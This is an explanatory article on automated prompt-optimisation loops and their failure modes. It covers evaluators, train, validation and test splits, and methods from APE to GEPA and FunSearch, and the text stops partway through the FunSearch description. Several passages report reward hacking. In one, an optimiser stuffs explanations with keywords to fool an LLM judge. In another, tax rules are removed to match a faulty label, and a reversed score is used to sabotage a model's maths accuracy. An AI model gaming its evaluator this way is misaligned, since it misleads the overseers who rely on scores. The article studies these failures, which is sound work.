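# Self-improving prompt loops: how evaluator feedback rewrites a generator's instructions, and what happens without human review

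## What a prompt loop consists of

A prompt is the text a language model receives as input: an instruction, some rules, perhaps a few worked examples, and the question or document to work on. *Efficient Prompting Methods for Large Language Models* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists three difficulties of writing prompts by hand: small differences in content can change a model's performance considerably, a model may interpret language differently from a person, and finding a good wording takes much trial and error. A self-improving prompt loop, or prompt loop, automates this trial and error. It runs a language model on a set of tasks, scores the outputs, uses the results to write a new prompt, and repeats the process.

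Researchers have built many such systems. EvoPrompt and GEPA rewrite instructions in ordinary language, and FunSearch applies a similar cycle to computer programs. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the general pattern. The system scores the prompts, keeps the promising ones in a pool, has a language model write new ones from that pool, and repeats these steps until it meets a stopping rule.

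### The parts and their names

The *generator* is the language model whose outputs the loop scores. The loop changes the generator's prompt but leaves its weights (the numbers set by training) fixed. The *evaluator* is whatever assigns the *score*, the number the loop is meant to raise. The *optimiser* is the procedure that proposes new prompts, called *candidates*, and keeps some of them. It usually includes a language model, sometimes the same one as the generator. A *rollout* is one run of the generator on one task for scoring. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) also count the evaluation as part of the rollout, and note that rollouts are often the expensive part of the loop.

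Write s_i(p) for the score, between 0 and 1, that the generator earns on example i with prompt p. With N examples the loop computes

S(p) = (s_1(p) + s_2(p) + … + s_N(p)) / N

and looks for the p that makes S(p) as large as possible. The people running the loop want something a little different. They want good results on every input the prompt will meet later, and the N examples are only a sample of those. Agrawal and colleagues write this into their statement of the problem, where the goal is the highest expected score over the whole distribution of tasks, within a fixed budget of rollouts. People also want the work itself done well (the intended task), and the score tracks that only as closely as the evaluator does. A loop can go wrong on either count.

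### One turn of a loop

In an invented example, a shop wants a language model to sort customers' emails into four groups: billing, delivery, returns and other. Someone at the shop has sorted 20 emails by hand. The first prompt contains only the names of the four groups and an instruction to choose one. The generator runs once on each email, and its answers match the hand sorting on 12 of them, so the score is 12/20, or 0.60. This takes 20 rollouts.

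The loop now gives the optimiser the current prompt and the eight misses, each with the email, the generator's answer and the right answer. Six of the eight come from customers who want their money back for a late or broken parcel. The generator filed these under delivery, but the shop files them under returns. The optimiser identifies the pattern and proposes a candidate, which is the old prompt plus a sentence telling the generator to answer "returns" if the customer asks for money back. In another 20 rollouts, five of the six refund emails come out right. But two emails from people whom the shop had charged twice, which the old prompt sent correctly to billing, now go to returns as well. The number of correct answers rises from 12 to 12 + 5 − 2 = 15, so the acceptance rule keeps the candidate. The next turn starts from the new prompt and its five failures.

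The score rose by three even though two emails got worse, which an average does not show. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *Beneath the Surface*. They ran four improvement methods on two agent programs and two benchmarks, which produced sixteen agents. The loops could change the prompt and, in some cases, the surrounding code. Every resulting agent solved some tasks that the starting agent had failed in all eight attempts, but also stopped solving some that the starting agent had solved. One agent's average success rose by 5.2 percentage points even though it stopped solving ten tasks. Some of these gains and losses are presumably luck, since a task that an agent solves once in eight attempts can drop to zero with no real change in the agent.

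Acceptance rules differ in whether a new prompt must raise the score or only avoid lowering it. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, keep a candidate only if it scores strictly higher than the best so far. In their basic setting, they show the optimiser four failures at a time. The experiments in *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) also require a higher score, measured on up to 100 examples set aside for the comparison. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report on months of running prompt loops over contracts and code, gives a rule that keeps a change if the pass rate does not fall, so an edit that makes no measurable difference stays in the prompt if it has passed the earlier checks.

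### Three kinds of evaluator

A *test program* runs the output and checks what happens, which suits code. The verdict is mechanical and repeatable, but it covers only what the tests cover. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) distinguishes a plausible patch, which passes a given set of tests, from a correct one, which behaves as intended on every input the program may meet. For *SWE-Proof* (2026), an adversarial auditor wrote extra tests for patches that had already passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects. A new test counted only if the known good patch passed it and the model's patch failed it. The auditor overturned 26.8% of the patches, though a patch could differ from the known good one on an unusual input without being wrong by the bug report. Tests can also be too strict. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes newly generated tests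 that may reject valid fixes because they depend on details such as a hard-coded error message.

The shop's evaluator instead compared answers with *reference answers* recorded beforehand. This takes little computation, but it can miss right answers in an unexpected form. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Australian clinical policy, exact matching counted "the entire limb" as wrong because the key read "entire_limb". *AusClinBench* then gave nine such questions a fixed list of options and reran the models. Failures in the affected category fell from 168 to 77, though some of that drop may have come from the options, which make guessing easier.

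The comparison also doesn't check whether the reference answers are correct. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces one fault in a tax benchmark to a program that omitted an instruction to keep an amount from falling below zero. Restoring the instruction changed 27 of 300 reference answers. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which is about turning questions into database queries, a language model judged 10.5% of the reference answers wrong, though that estimate is affected by the model's mistakes.

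Many tasks, such as summarising a text, redrafting a contract clause or explaining an idea, have neither a test nor a single right answer. For these, loops use an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads the output and returns a verdict. It can assess almost any output, but its verdict doesn't measure whatever it misreads or undervalues. Wahi's field report describes a program that kept reserving memory without releasing it, and so would crash under steady load. The judge rated its robustness 4 out of 5 and described the code as idiomatic, while a human expert rated it 1. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but a judge that regularly favours tidy-looking code will reward tidiness on each turn of the loop.

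An evaluator may return text as well as a score. Agrawal and colleagues pass compiler errors and failed rubric items to the optimiser along with the score. People can also supply written feedback, and *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025) treats human feedback and feedback from language models as separate categories.

### Training examples, validation set and held-out test set

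The shop's loop used the same 20 emails to supply the failures and to decide whether to keep the new prompt, which is a weak check. A prompt that gets 60% of such emails right in the long run will get 15 or more right on a random batch of 20 about one time in eight. A loop that tries many candidates will therefore keep some that scored well by luck. Worse, the optimiser is given the failures and could copy their answers into the prompt.

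The standard remedy is to split the examples into training, validation and test sets. The optimiser receives failures from the training set, and the loop chooses among candidates by their validation scores. The test set is used only to estimate performance on new inputs. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, follow this scheme closely. They divide 100, 200 or 300 examples equally between training and validation, run up to three rounds, and score the surviving prompt on 200 separate test questions. Yang and Shi use one set both to find failures and to select candidates, but they score the final candidate once on a second set that the search never uses.

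A test set used more than once can become a second validation set. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a theoretical companion to the field report, points out that even a test score alone carries information if it repeatedly influences which candidate people select or when they stop. Test sets are also limited by their size. The largest suite in Wahi's field report had 100 cases, 19 of them held out. Most of the others held out only four to eight, so a single case moved the test score by 12 to 25 percentage points. Test sets this small can reveal a collapse but little else.

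### What stays behind after the loop ends

Two other techniques use feedback to improve a model's output. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the task and changes its weights. Self-refinement leaves both the weights and the standing instructions unchanged. In *Self-Refine* (2023), one model drafts an answer, comments on its own draft and revises it. The method improved results by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, but each revision improves only the current answer, and the next question starts from the original prompt.

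A prompt loop saves an instruction for later use. Wahi argues in a theoretical paper that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can therefore spoil a whole class of future answers, whereas a misleading explanation from one round of refinement may spoil one. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, call this capacity of saved material to shape later behaviour "reusable influence". They add that a good score is evidence that an update was useful where the loop tried it, but not permission to use it everywhere.

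Text has an advantage over weights here because anyone can read the accepted instruction, compare it with the previous version and restore the old one. But reading an instruction doesn't always reveal its faults. The shop's sentence about refunds looks sensible, and only running the prompt on the double-charge emails shows what it breaks. Restoring the old prompt also doesn't recover emails that have already gone to the wrong desk, and if later candidates were derived from the bad one, they may still contain its faulty sentence. Chen and colleagues found little evidence in the literature on repairing such candidates.

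### Three failures that look alike on the scoreboard

In each of the following cases from Wahi's field report, the score went up while the system's actual performance stayed the same or got worse.

A prompt *overfits* when it improves on the examples used to tune it but not on new ones. One loop tuned a prompt for rating code quality on 15 repositories, and the prompt's ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 80% of them. They matched for 51.9% of the full set of 54, which includes those 15. If the prompt repeated its earlier result on the 15, it matched on only about 41% of the other 39. Part of the drop may come from the reference ratings, because senior engineers scored the 15 and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the rest.

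*Reward hacking* means raising the score by exploiting a fault in the evaluator. In one loop on compliance documents, an LLM judge gave too much weight to certain keywords, and the optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with a stock passage full of them. The judge's pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the generator's precision in finding defects did not change.

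The third case began with a faulty label. A program that imported reviewers' decisions recorded a clause as compliant whenever a certain string was missing from the file, and it marked one agreement compliant even though the agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses. Every part after the import worked as designed. The generator correctly reported the omission, the evaluator followed the label and marked the report wrong, and the optimiser then removed the tax rules from the prompt.

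Reward hacking and faithfully following a bad label are not sharply distinct, since in both the evaluator rewards the wrong thing, but it is useful to separate them because different checks find them. Testing on fresh examples exposes overfitting but not the keyword trick, because the same judge would pass the same stock passage on any new contract. Detecting the keyword trick takes a different evaluator or a count of the defects actually found. A second evaluator that uses the same corrupted labels will also approve the deletion of the tax rules, so finding that fault requires checking the agreement itself or what the reviewer wrote about it.

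### What "unsupervised" means

A prompt loop is unsupervised if no person inspects a change before the loop keeps it. Elsewhere in machine learning, "unsupervised" refers to learning from data without labels. *REprompt* (2026) uses a third term, "self-supervised", for prompt optimisation in which an LLM judge replaces external supervision by comparing outputs in pairs. The shop's loop had a hand-sorted answer for every email but was still unsupervised, because nobody read the sentence about refunds before it took effect.

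Chen and colleagues separate proposing an update, selecting one, and committing it to the system's saved state. Human review belongs before the commitment, so without it the loop commits updates based on its automatic checks alone.

People can do plenty of work before and after such a loop runs. Krazius and colleagues chose the datasets and the accuracy measure, and they analysed the final results. In between, validation accuracy selected the prompts, and none of the eight steps in their procedure requires a person to read one. Designing the evaluator and reading the final prompt are both worth doing. A person reading that prompt may well catch a bad rule, but by then every candidate generated after the rule appeared may have built on it.

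Some arrangements are close to the boundary between supervised and unsupervised loops. Agrawal and colleagues allow the optimiser to use people's written comments on training examples as feedback. If people wrote those comments before the run, nobody has looked at the candidate, and the loop is still unsupervised. If someone grades the candidate's outputs before the loop keeps or discards it, that is human review, even if the grader never sees the prompt.

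## How prompt optimisers turn evaluator feedback into new instructions

The shop's optimiser received every email the generator had misfiled, along with the right answer. Many published optimisers receive less. Each uses a language model, called the *writing model* below, to write the new prompts, and the methods differ mainly in how much of the evaluator's output reaches that model. In early methods, the evaluator produces only a score, which the writing model may never receive. Later methods pass on mistakes, written criticism, or the full record of a failed run.

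### APE and OPRO

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) introduced APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer) in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. The writing model receives a few inputs with their correct outputs and guesses the instruction that would produce those outputs. APE repeats this step to build a pool of candidate instructions. The generator tries every candidate on a small random subset of the training examples, then APE discards the weak ones and tests the rest on further examples. It runs the last few on the whole training set and keeps the one with the highest score.

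The score can be the share of exactly correct answers, or it can be log P(A | p, Q), the log probability that the generator assigns to the correct answer A given prompt p and question Q. The log probability can distinguish between two prompts that both fail, because one may have made the correct answer more likely.

APE can also have the writing model produce variants of the best candidates. Zhou and colleagues found that this step improved the pool as a whole but usually left the top instruction unchanged, so they leave it off by default. Without it, APE generates candidates once and selects the best, and the writing model receives nothing from the evaluator.

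APE's instructions matched or outperformed human-written ones on each of 24 small language tasks with InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. Their interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, was 0.810, compared with 0.749 for the human-written instructions. But accuracy fell on three tasks, including finding rhymes, when worked examples followed the chosen instruction. Zhou and colleagues suspect that those instructions had overfitted to the setting without examples, which the search had used to score them.

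*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), in which a language model writes new instructions based on how earlier ones scored. The model sees a list of earlier instructions with their training accuracies, sorted from worst to best, and a few sample questions. It then writes up to eight new instructions, which the loop scores and adds to the list.

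Yang and colleagues first tested whether a model can learn from such a list on problems with numerical answers. In one, the model had to find the slope and intercept of a line from earlier guesses and their errors. When the error shrank as the guesses moved from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of three models to try (8, 4) next. The approach worked less well on larger problems. All three models found the shortest route through 10 points in all five test problems, but none did so with 50 points. GPT-4's 50-point routes were 11% too long on average, slightly worse than those from a simple insertion rule. Instructions can't be adjusted along a numerical scale, so the model writing them has to guess what the high-scoring ones have in common.

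OPRO's best-known result is on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the generator. The instruction "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" scored 80.2%, compared with 71.8% for the standard "Let's think step by step", 58.8% for a wordier version of the same request, and 34.0% for no instruction. On some tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, OPRO's prompts beat human-written ones by up to 50%. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), a rerun that follows the original settings, reports a limit of 100 steps, with each instruction scored on 3.5% of GSM8K's training questions. At eight instructions a step, that is up to 800 candidates.

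These results come from models that are long out of date, so they don't predict what the same methods would gain now, but they suggest what a search guided by scores tends to find. The winning GSM8K instructions encourage careful reasoning in general and don't address any particular kind of mistake.

### EvoPrompt

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) searches for prompts with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of solutions, combines and alters them, and retains the best. Classical versions change single elements at random, which would mostly produce nonsense if applied to the words of a sentence. EvoPrompt instead has a language model, GPT-3.5 in the experiments, combine and alter the prompts by following written steps and one worked example.

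In the main experiments, EvoPrompt starts with a population of ten prompts. People had already written some of these for the task, and GPT-3.5 generates the rest as variations. Guo and colleagues also tried starting from their worst prompts. On SST-5, which grades sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale, one version of EvoPrompt reached 47.8% from the ten worst prompts and 49.6% from the ten best.

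**The genetic-algorithm version.** The loop first scores every prompt on a validation set. It then draws two parents by "roulette wheel", where a prompt with score s_i has the probability

P(i) = s_i / (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_N)

of being drawn. With three prompts that score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.70, the probabilities are 30%, 35% and 35%. Prompts for the same task often have similar scores, so this draw favours the better ones only slightly. Guo and colleagues' own comparison fits that. Averaged over two tasks, the roulette wheel reached 48.2 and a purely random choice of parents 47.5.

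The writing model then performs *crossover*, which combines the two parents, and *mutation*, which alters the result. Suppose the shop's loop has drawn these invented parents:

- Parent 1: "Read the customer's email and name the group it belongs to."
- Parent 2: "Decide what the customer wants the shop to do. Answer with one word."

Crossover might give "Read the customer's email, decide what the customer wants the shop to do, and answer with one word." Mutation might then change "decide what the customer wants the shop to do" to "work out what the shop has to do next". The loop scores the new prompt and repeats the procedure until it has ten new prompts. It then keeps the best ten of the twenty old and new prompts.

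The child prompt in this example would probably help with the refund emails, since it directs the generator to what the customer is asking for. But that would be luck, because the writing model received only two prompts and an instruction to combine them. Nothing in that input identified refunds as the problem, so the model could just as easily have dropped the useful half of Parent 2.

**The differential-evolution version.** Differential evolution was designed for lists of numbers. To improve a solution x, it takes three others, a, b and c, and computes y = a + F(b − c), where F sets the size of the change. If a = 5, b = 7, c = 3 and F = 0.5, then y = 7. A trial solution takes some of its components from x and the others from y, and it replaces x if it scores better. EvoPrompt imitates this in words. Each prompt in the population has its turn as the *base prompt*, the counterpart of x, and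 goes through five steps:

1. The loop picks two other prompts at random, and the writing model finds where they differ (b − c). If they are "Name the group this email belongs to" and "Name the group this complaint belongs to", the difference is "email" and "complaint".
2. The writing model alters only those parts, for instance to "message" and "request".
3. It works the altered parts into the best prompt found so far (a). "Read the email and answer with one word" becomes "Read the request and answer with one word".
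4. It crosses the result with the base prompt. If that was "Think about what the shop must do, then name the group", the child could be "Think about what the shop must do about the request, then answer with one word".
5. The loop scores the child and keeps either it or the base prompt, whichever did better.

The first two steps alter only the parts where two surviving prompts differ, which is safer because whatever the prompts share has probably helped them survive. On Subj, which tests whether a model can tell subjective sentences from objective ones, this approach scored 75.6%, against 69.9% when the writing model could alter everything. Using a random prompt in step 3 instead of the best one scored 69.8%. But on a text-simplification task, the same changes affected the result by less than half a point, so the case for the design depends mostly on one dataset.

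The two versions use the score slightly differently. In the genetic algorithm, it weights the choice of parents and determines which prompts survive. In differential evolution, it identifies the best prompt for step 3 and determines which prompt wins in step 5, while the other two parents are chosen at random. The writing model does not receive any diagnosis of the generator's errors in either version.

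With Alpaca-7B, a small open model from 2023, as the generator, hand-written instructions averaged 71.1% accuracy on seven classification tasks, compared with 73.8% for APE, 76.3% for the genetic algorithm and 77.1% for differential evolution. On 22 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard with GPT-3.5, differential evolution beat "Let's think step by step" by an average of 3.5 points, and the genetic algorithm beat it by 2.5. The GPT-3.5 results come from a single run, with validation sets of only 50 examples. The classification validation sets had 200 examples, so ten rounds of ten prompts take about 20,000 rollouts.

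Some of the highest-scoring prompts are strange. The best one for TREC, which sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, asks for answers "understandable for non-native English speakers" and mixes up the task's inputs and outputs. It scored 68.0%, against 50.6% for the hand-written instruction. A search that selects prompts only by score keeps whatever scores well, and someone reading this prompt could not easily tell which words had helped.

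### Promptbreeder

EvoPrompt uses fixed, human-written instructions for crossover and mutation. *Promptbreeder* (2023) evolves such instructions as well as the *task prompts* that the generator follows. It keeps a set of *mutation prompts*, which the writing model follows when it changes a task prompt. For example, the system might rewrite the mutation prompt "make this instruction shorter" as "rewrite this instruction for someone who has never done the task", then use the new version to produce more task prompts. It can also use the model's worked solutions to write new prompts. *Promptbreeder* calls this Lamarckian mutation, after the old theory that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life.

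*Promptbreeder* points out a limit of the method, which generates new ways of producing candidates but no new ways of evaluating them. Better mutation prompts won't correct a fault in the evaluator, and they may help the search find it sooner.

### Criticism as a gradient: ProTeGi and TextGrad

Two further methods give the writing model an account of what went wrong. Both describe this account as a *gradient*, a term from the training of neural networks. There, the gradient of the error L with respect to a weight w measures how much L changes when w changes a little, and training moves each weight a small step the other way:

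w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is the size of the step. A prompt consists of words, so it has no such derivative. A language model can, however, write down what is wrong with the prompt, and a second request can have it edit the prompt accordingly. The criticism then takes the place of ∂L/∂w, and the edit takes the place of the subtraction.

ProTeGi (2023), by Pryzant and colleagues, applies this to a single prompt. According to Zhou and Cheng's *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026), a model criticises the prompt based on examples where it fails, then uses that criticism, called a "textual gradient", to edit the prompt. For the shop, the criticism might be that the prompt never explains where refund requests for late parcels belong, and the edit would add that explanation. ProTeGi keeps several of the highest-scoring prompts at each stage, a method called beam search.

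TextGrad extends the idea to systems that chain several model calls. It passes criticism back from the last call to the first, much as backpropagation passes gradients back through the layers of a neural network. Suppose the shop's system first summarises each email and then sorts the summary. A customer wants money back for a late parcel, but the summary mentions only the lateness, so the sorter answers "delivery" instead of "returns". TextGrad turns the criticism of that answer into a criticism of the summary for leaving out the refund, and then into a criticism of the summarising prompt for not asking what the customer wants. It then edits the summarising prompt, which caused the mistake, even though the sorter gave the wrong answer.

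Textual criticism is only loosely analogous to a gradient. A small enough gradient step is guaranteed to reduce the error on the data used to compute the gradient, as long as the gradient isn't zero. Editing a prompt in response to a criticism has no such guarantee, since the criticism may be wrong about the cause and the edit may break something else. Researchers have since tested whether textual criticism behaves like a gradient and whether simpler search works as well, and have measured how often TextGrad leads to reward hacking.

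Rival research teams have rerun both methods. Guo and colleagues ran ProTeGi, under its other name APO, on four two-way classification tasks with Alpaca-7B. It scored 70.6% on Subj, the same as EvoPrompt's genetic algorithm and five points below its differential evolution version. On the other three tasks, all the methods scored within about 1.3 points of each other. Criticising prompts therefore gave no visible advantage over recombining them without criticism in these tests, though hand-written prompts already scored about 90% on those three tasks, which left little room for improvement.

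Agrawal and colleagues compared TextGrad with their own method, GEPA, on six tasks, using GPT-4.1 Mini and the same rollout budget for both. TextGrad raised the average score from 53.0% to 59.1%, and GEPA raised it to 65.2%. In their setup, GEPA could take separate feedback for each part of a system but TextGrad couldn't, so part of the difference may come from the information each method received.

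### GEPA, one iteration at a time

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) combines an evolutionary search with written feedback. Like TextGrad, it works on systems with one or more prompts, each belonging to a *module*. A module might write a search query or summarise the documents that a search found. GEPA starts with a pool containing only the original system and repeats these steps until it has used up its budget of rollouts:

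1. Choose a parent from the pool, by a rule explained below, and a module to change. The modules take turns.
2. Run the parent on three training examples and record the *trace* of each run, which includes the module's inputs, its reasoning and its outputs.
3. Have the evaluator return a score and a text for each run.
4. Give the writing model the module's current prompt with the traces, scores and texts, and have it write a new prompt.
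5. Run the changed system on the same three examples. Discard it unless the score has gone up.
6. Run a system that passes on the whole validation set, and add it to the pool.

At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the validation set.

The content of the evaluator's text depends on the task. Two of the six test tasks, HotpotQA and HoVer, require a system to find several Wikipedia articles, and the text names the ones it has yet to find. For IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact constraints on its output, the text lists which constraints the answer met and which it missed. For PUPA, a task about hiding personal details from an outside model, the text gives only the two numbers that make up the score. GEPA's project page calls this kind of feedback the text equivalent of a gradient.

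The writing model has standing instructions to pick out specialised facts about the task and put them in the new prompt, because the generator may not have them later. This produces long and specific prompts. For HotpotQA, the module that writes the second search query began with a single line naming its inputs and output. GEPA turned this line into a page of advice, including an explanation that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question is about, and a sample query about the population of the Madeira archipelago. Such prompts are far more informative than "take a deep breath", but details of training examples can end up in a permanent instruction.

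Testing on three examples takes little compute, but it is a weak filter. If every answer were an independent coin toss, a new prompt only as good as its parent would still beat it on three examples about 34% of the time. Running both prompts on the same examples should reduce that figure, but many useless edits will still pass. Most of the selection happens on the validation set, where GEPA also uses most of its rollouts.

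### The Pareto front and merging

The simplest rule for choosing a parent is to take the prompt with the highest average score. Agrawal and colleagues found that such a search tends to get stuck. It finds one good strategy and uses up the budget trying to refine it. GEPA chooses from a *Pareto front* instead. As Zhou and Cheng define it, a prompt is on the front if no other prompt is at least as good on every example and strictly better on at least one.

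An invented case with three candidates and four validation emails shows the effect:

| Candidate | Email 1 | Email 2 | Email 3 | Email 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

A gets right every email that B does, and also email 3, so A *dominates* B, and B cannot be a parent. C has the lowest average but is the only candidate to get email 4 right, so it stays. GEPA then picks a parent at random from the remaining candidates, weighting each by the number of examples on which it has the best score. A has the best score on three emails and C on one, so C is chosen one time in four. The parts of C's instructions that help with email 4 can therefore survive and be developed further. One weakness of the rule is that a single lucky answer to a hard example is enough to put a poor prompt on the front.

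Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA's rule for picking parent prompts by changing only that rule and running Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on four tasks. Always picking the best prompt raised the average score by 6.1 points, picking from a beam of four raised it by 5.1, and picking from the Pareto front raised it by 12.4. On IFBench, always picking the best prompt left the score 6.5 points below that of the starting prompt.

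*Merging*, GEPA's form of crossover, combines two candidates on the front that share an ancestor, score at least as well as that ancestor, and have improved different modules. If one has a better query-writing prompt and the other a better summarising prompt, the merged system takes both. If both have changed the same module, it takes the higher-scoring candidate's prompt. Merging copies whole prompts, so unlike EvoPrompt's crossover, it doesn't need a model to write new ones.

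Merging raised the average gain over the six tasks from 12.2 to 13.3 points with GPT-4.1 Mini, but lowered it from 9.6 to 7.2 with Qwen3 8B. The drop came mostly from IFBench, where the score fell from 38.6% to 28.2%, compared with 36.9% for the unimproved system. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to poorly timed merging, since they used the same merge settings for both models.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

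The main claim about GEPA is that it outperforms GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement-learning method. GRPO has a model produce a group of answers to the same question, compares their scores, and adjusts the model's weights to make the better answers more likely. In the version of their paper published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat GRPO by an average of 6 percentage points over six tasks, and by up to 19 points, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The generator was Qwen3 8B, and GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per task.

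The individual results make the claim look narrower:

| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's lead | GEPA's total rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | +19.0 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | +13.7 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | +5.2 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | +2.7 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | +0.7 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | −6.0 | 1,839 |

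Most of GEPA's lead over GRPO comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks the lead averages less than one point, and GRPO scores higher on AIME-2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems. HotpotQA and HoVer are also the tasks on which the evaluator's text names the missing articles. This fits Agrawal and colleagues' argument that written feedback carries more information than a number. It also means GEPA had information that GRPO, which learns from scores alone, didn't have.

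The 35-fold reduction in rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. The run continued to 3,593, and the later rollouts were needed to show that no better prompt would turn up. GRPO also made the model slightly worse on IFBench, so the ratio there compares GEPA with a failed training run. Over whole runs, GEPA used about six times fewer rollouts than GRPO on average, which is still a large reduction. GEPA also works on models whose weights are not available. All the GEPA runs on GPT-4.1 Mini without merging cost $86 in total.

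Averaged over all six tasks, GEPA beats MIPROv2, an optimiser that chooses instructions and worked examples together, by about 7 points with either model. The lead of over 10 points that Agrawal and colleagues also claim in the abstract appears only on individual tasks. Prompts that GEPA had developed on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points when used unchanged, so their advice was not specific to one model.

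GEPA will also optimise for a bad goal if the score rewards one. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that GEPA searched for prompts that described the task correctly but made GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME-2025. It found one that mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into the instructions. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model copied the placeholder from the formatting rule instead of giving its answer.

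### Whether more feedback gives better prompts

From APE to GEPA, the writing model receives more and more of the evaluator's feedback, but the methods also differ in their search rules, models and budgets, so comparing their published results can't show how much the extra feedback helps. Zhou and Cheng used a fixed search modelled on GEPA and varied what the writing model received. They used Qwen3.5-9B as both generator and writing model on five datasets, with a starting average of 45.9%.

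In this experiment, the final prompts averaged 53.9% when the writing model received only failures and 49.6% when it received a random mix of successes and failures. They averaged about the same as with the random mix, 50.4%, when the model received no examples but the loop still tested each proposal on three examples before accepting it. Without that test, the average was 47.3%.

The advantage of showing failures came almost entirely from LiveBench-Math, where accuracy doubled from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other four datasets, prompts written from failures averaged 50.4%, and prompts written without seeing failures but still tested averaged 51.4%. Zhou and Cheng ran each combination once, with test sets of about 100 to 150 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance. The gain on LiveBench-Math is too large for that. Showing failures seems to help a lot when they reveal a fault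 that an instruction can fix, and not much otherwise.

The table below sets out the methods by what reaches the writing model and how each loop chooses among the results.

| Method | What the writing model receives | What the loop keeps | How it selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE | Example inputs with correct outputs | The highest-scoring instructions | Score on successive subsets, then on the whole training set |
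| OPRO | Earlier instructions with their accuracies, and sample questions | A scored list of instructions | Training accuracy |
| EvoPrompt, genetic algorithm | Two parent prompts | The best ten of parents and children | Score weights the draw of parents and decides survival |
| EvoPrompt, differential evolution | Two random prompts, the best prompt and the base prompt | A population of constant size | The better of the base prompt and its child |
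| Promptbreeder | Task prompts, mutation prompts and worked solutions | Task prompts and mutation prompts | Score from a fixed evaluator |
| ProTeGi | Mistakes, and a criticism based on them | Several of the best prompts | Beam search by score |
| TextGrad | Criticism passed back from the final output | The best prompt so far | Score |
| GEPA | Traces, scores and the evaluator's text for three examples | Every candidate that passed the three-example test | Pareto front for parents, validation average for the final prompt |

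## How code-search systems turn test scores into new prompts

Code-search systems use prompts to find a good computer program, whereas prompt optimisers look for a good prompt to keep. In code search, a language model writes programs, and an evaluator runs and scores them. The system then builds a new prompt for each round from earlier programs that scored well.

The generator in these systems is the model that writes programs, because the evaluator scores those programs. In the simplest version, the optimiser is a set of rules for drawing programs from a database, with no second language model. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a version, Google DeepMind's FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space".

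### The cap-set problem

FunSearch is meant for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as the cap-set problem, where the goal is to find the largest cap set. A cap set is a collection of vectors of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to all zeros. The vectors are added position by position, with 3 counting as 0 and 4 as 1.

With n = 2 there are nine vectors. A cap set can't contain (0,0), (0,1) and (0,2) together, because they add up to (0,3), which counts as (0,0). The largest cap sets have four vectors, for instance (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1).

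Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to n = 6. With n = 8 there are 3^8 = 6,561 vectors, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the number of possibilities to search at around 3^1,600. Checking a proposed answer is much easier. For any two vectors, only one other vector brings the sum to zero, so a computer can check whether that vector is in the set for each pair. A set of 512 vectors has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs, which a computer can check in a moment.

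### FunSearch, one round at a time

The user supplies an evaluator and usually a *skeleton*, a program with one part left open. For cap sets, the evaluator returns the size of the set. The skeleton starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority vector that doesn't break the rule, until none is left. FunSearch evolves only the function `priority`, which takes a vector and returns a number, and leaves the rest of the skeleton fixed.

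The first version of `priority` gives every vector the same number. If ties go to whichever vector comes first in counting order, the skeleton collects exactly the vectors made of 0s and 1s, of which there are 2^8 = 256 in eight dimensions. A better function has to order the vectors so that the skeleton can collect more.

One round goes as follows:

1. FunSearch picks one of several separate groups of programs, called *islands*, and draws two `priority` functions from it.
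2. It writes both into a prompt, the lower-scoring one as `priority_v0` and the higher-scoring one as `priority_v1`. Below them it puts the first line of `priority_v2`, with nothing after it.
3. The generator completes `priority_v2`.
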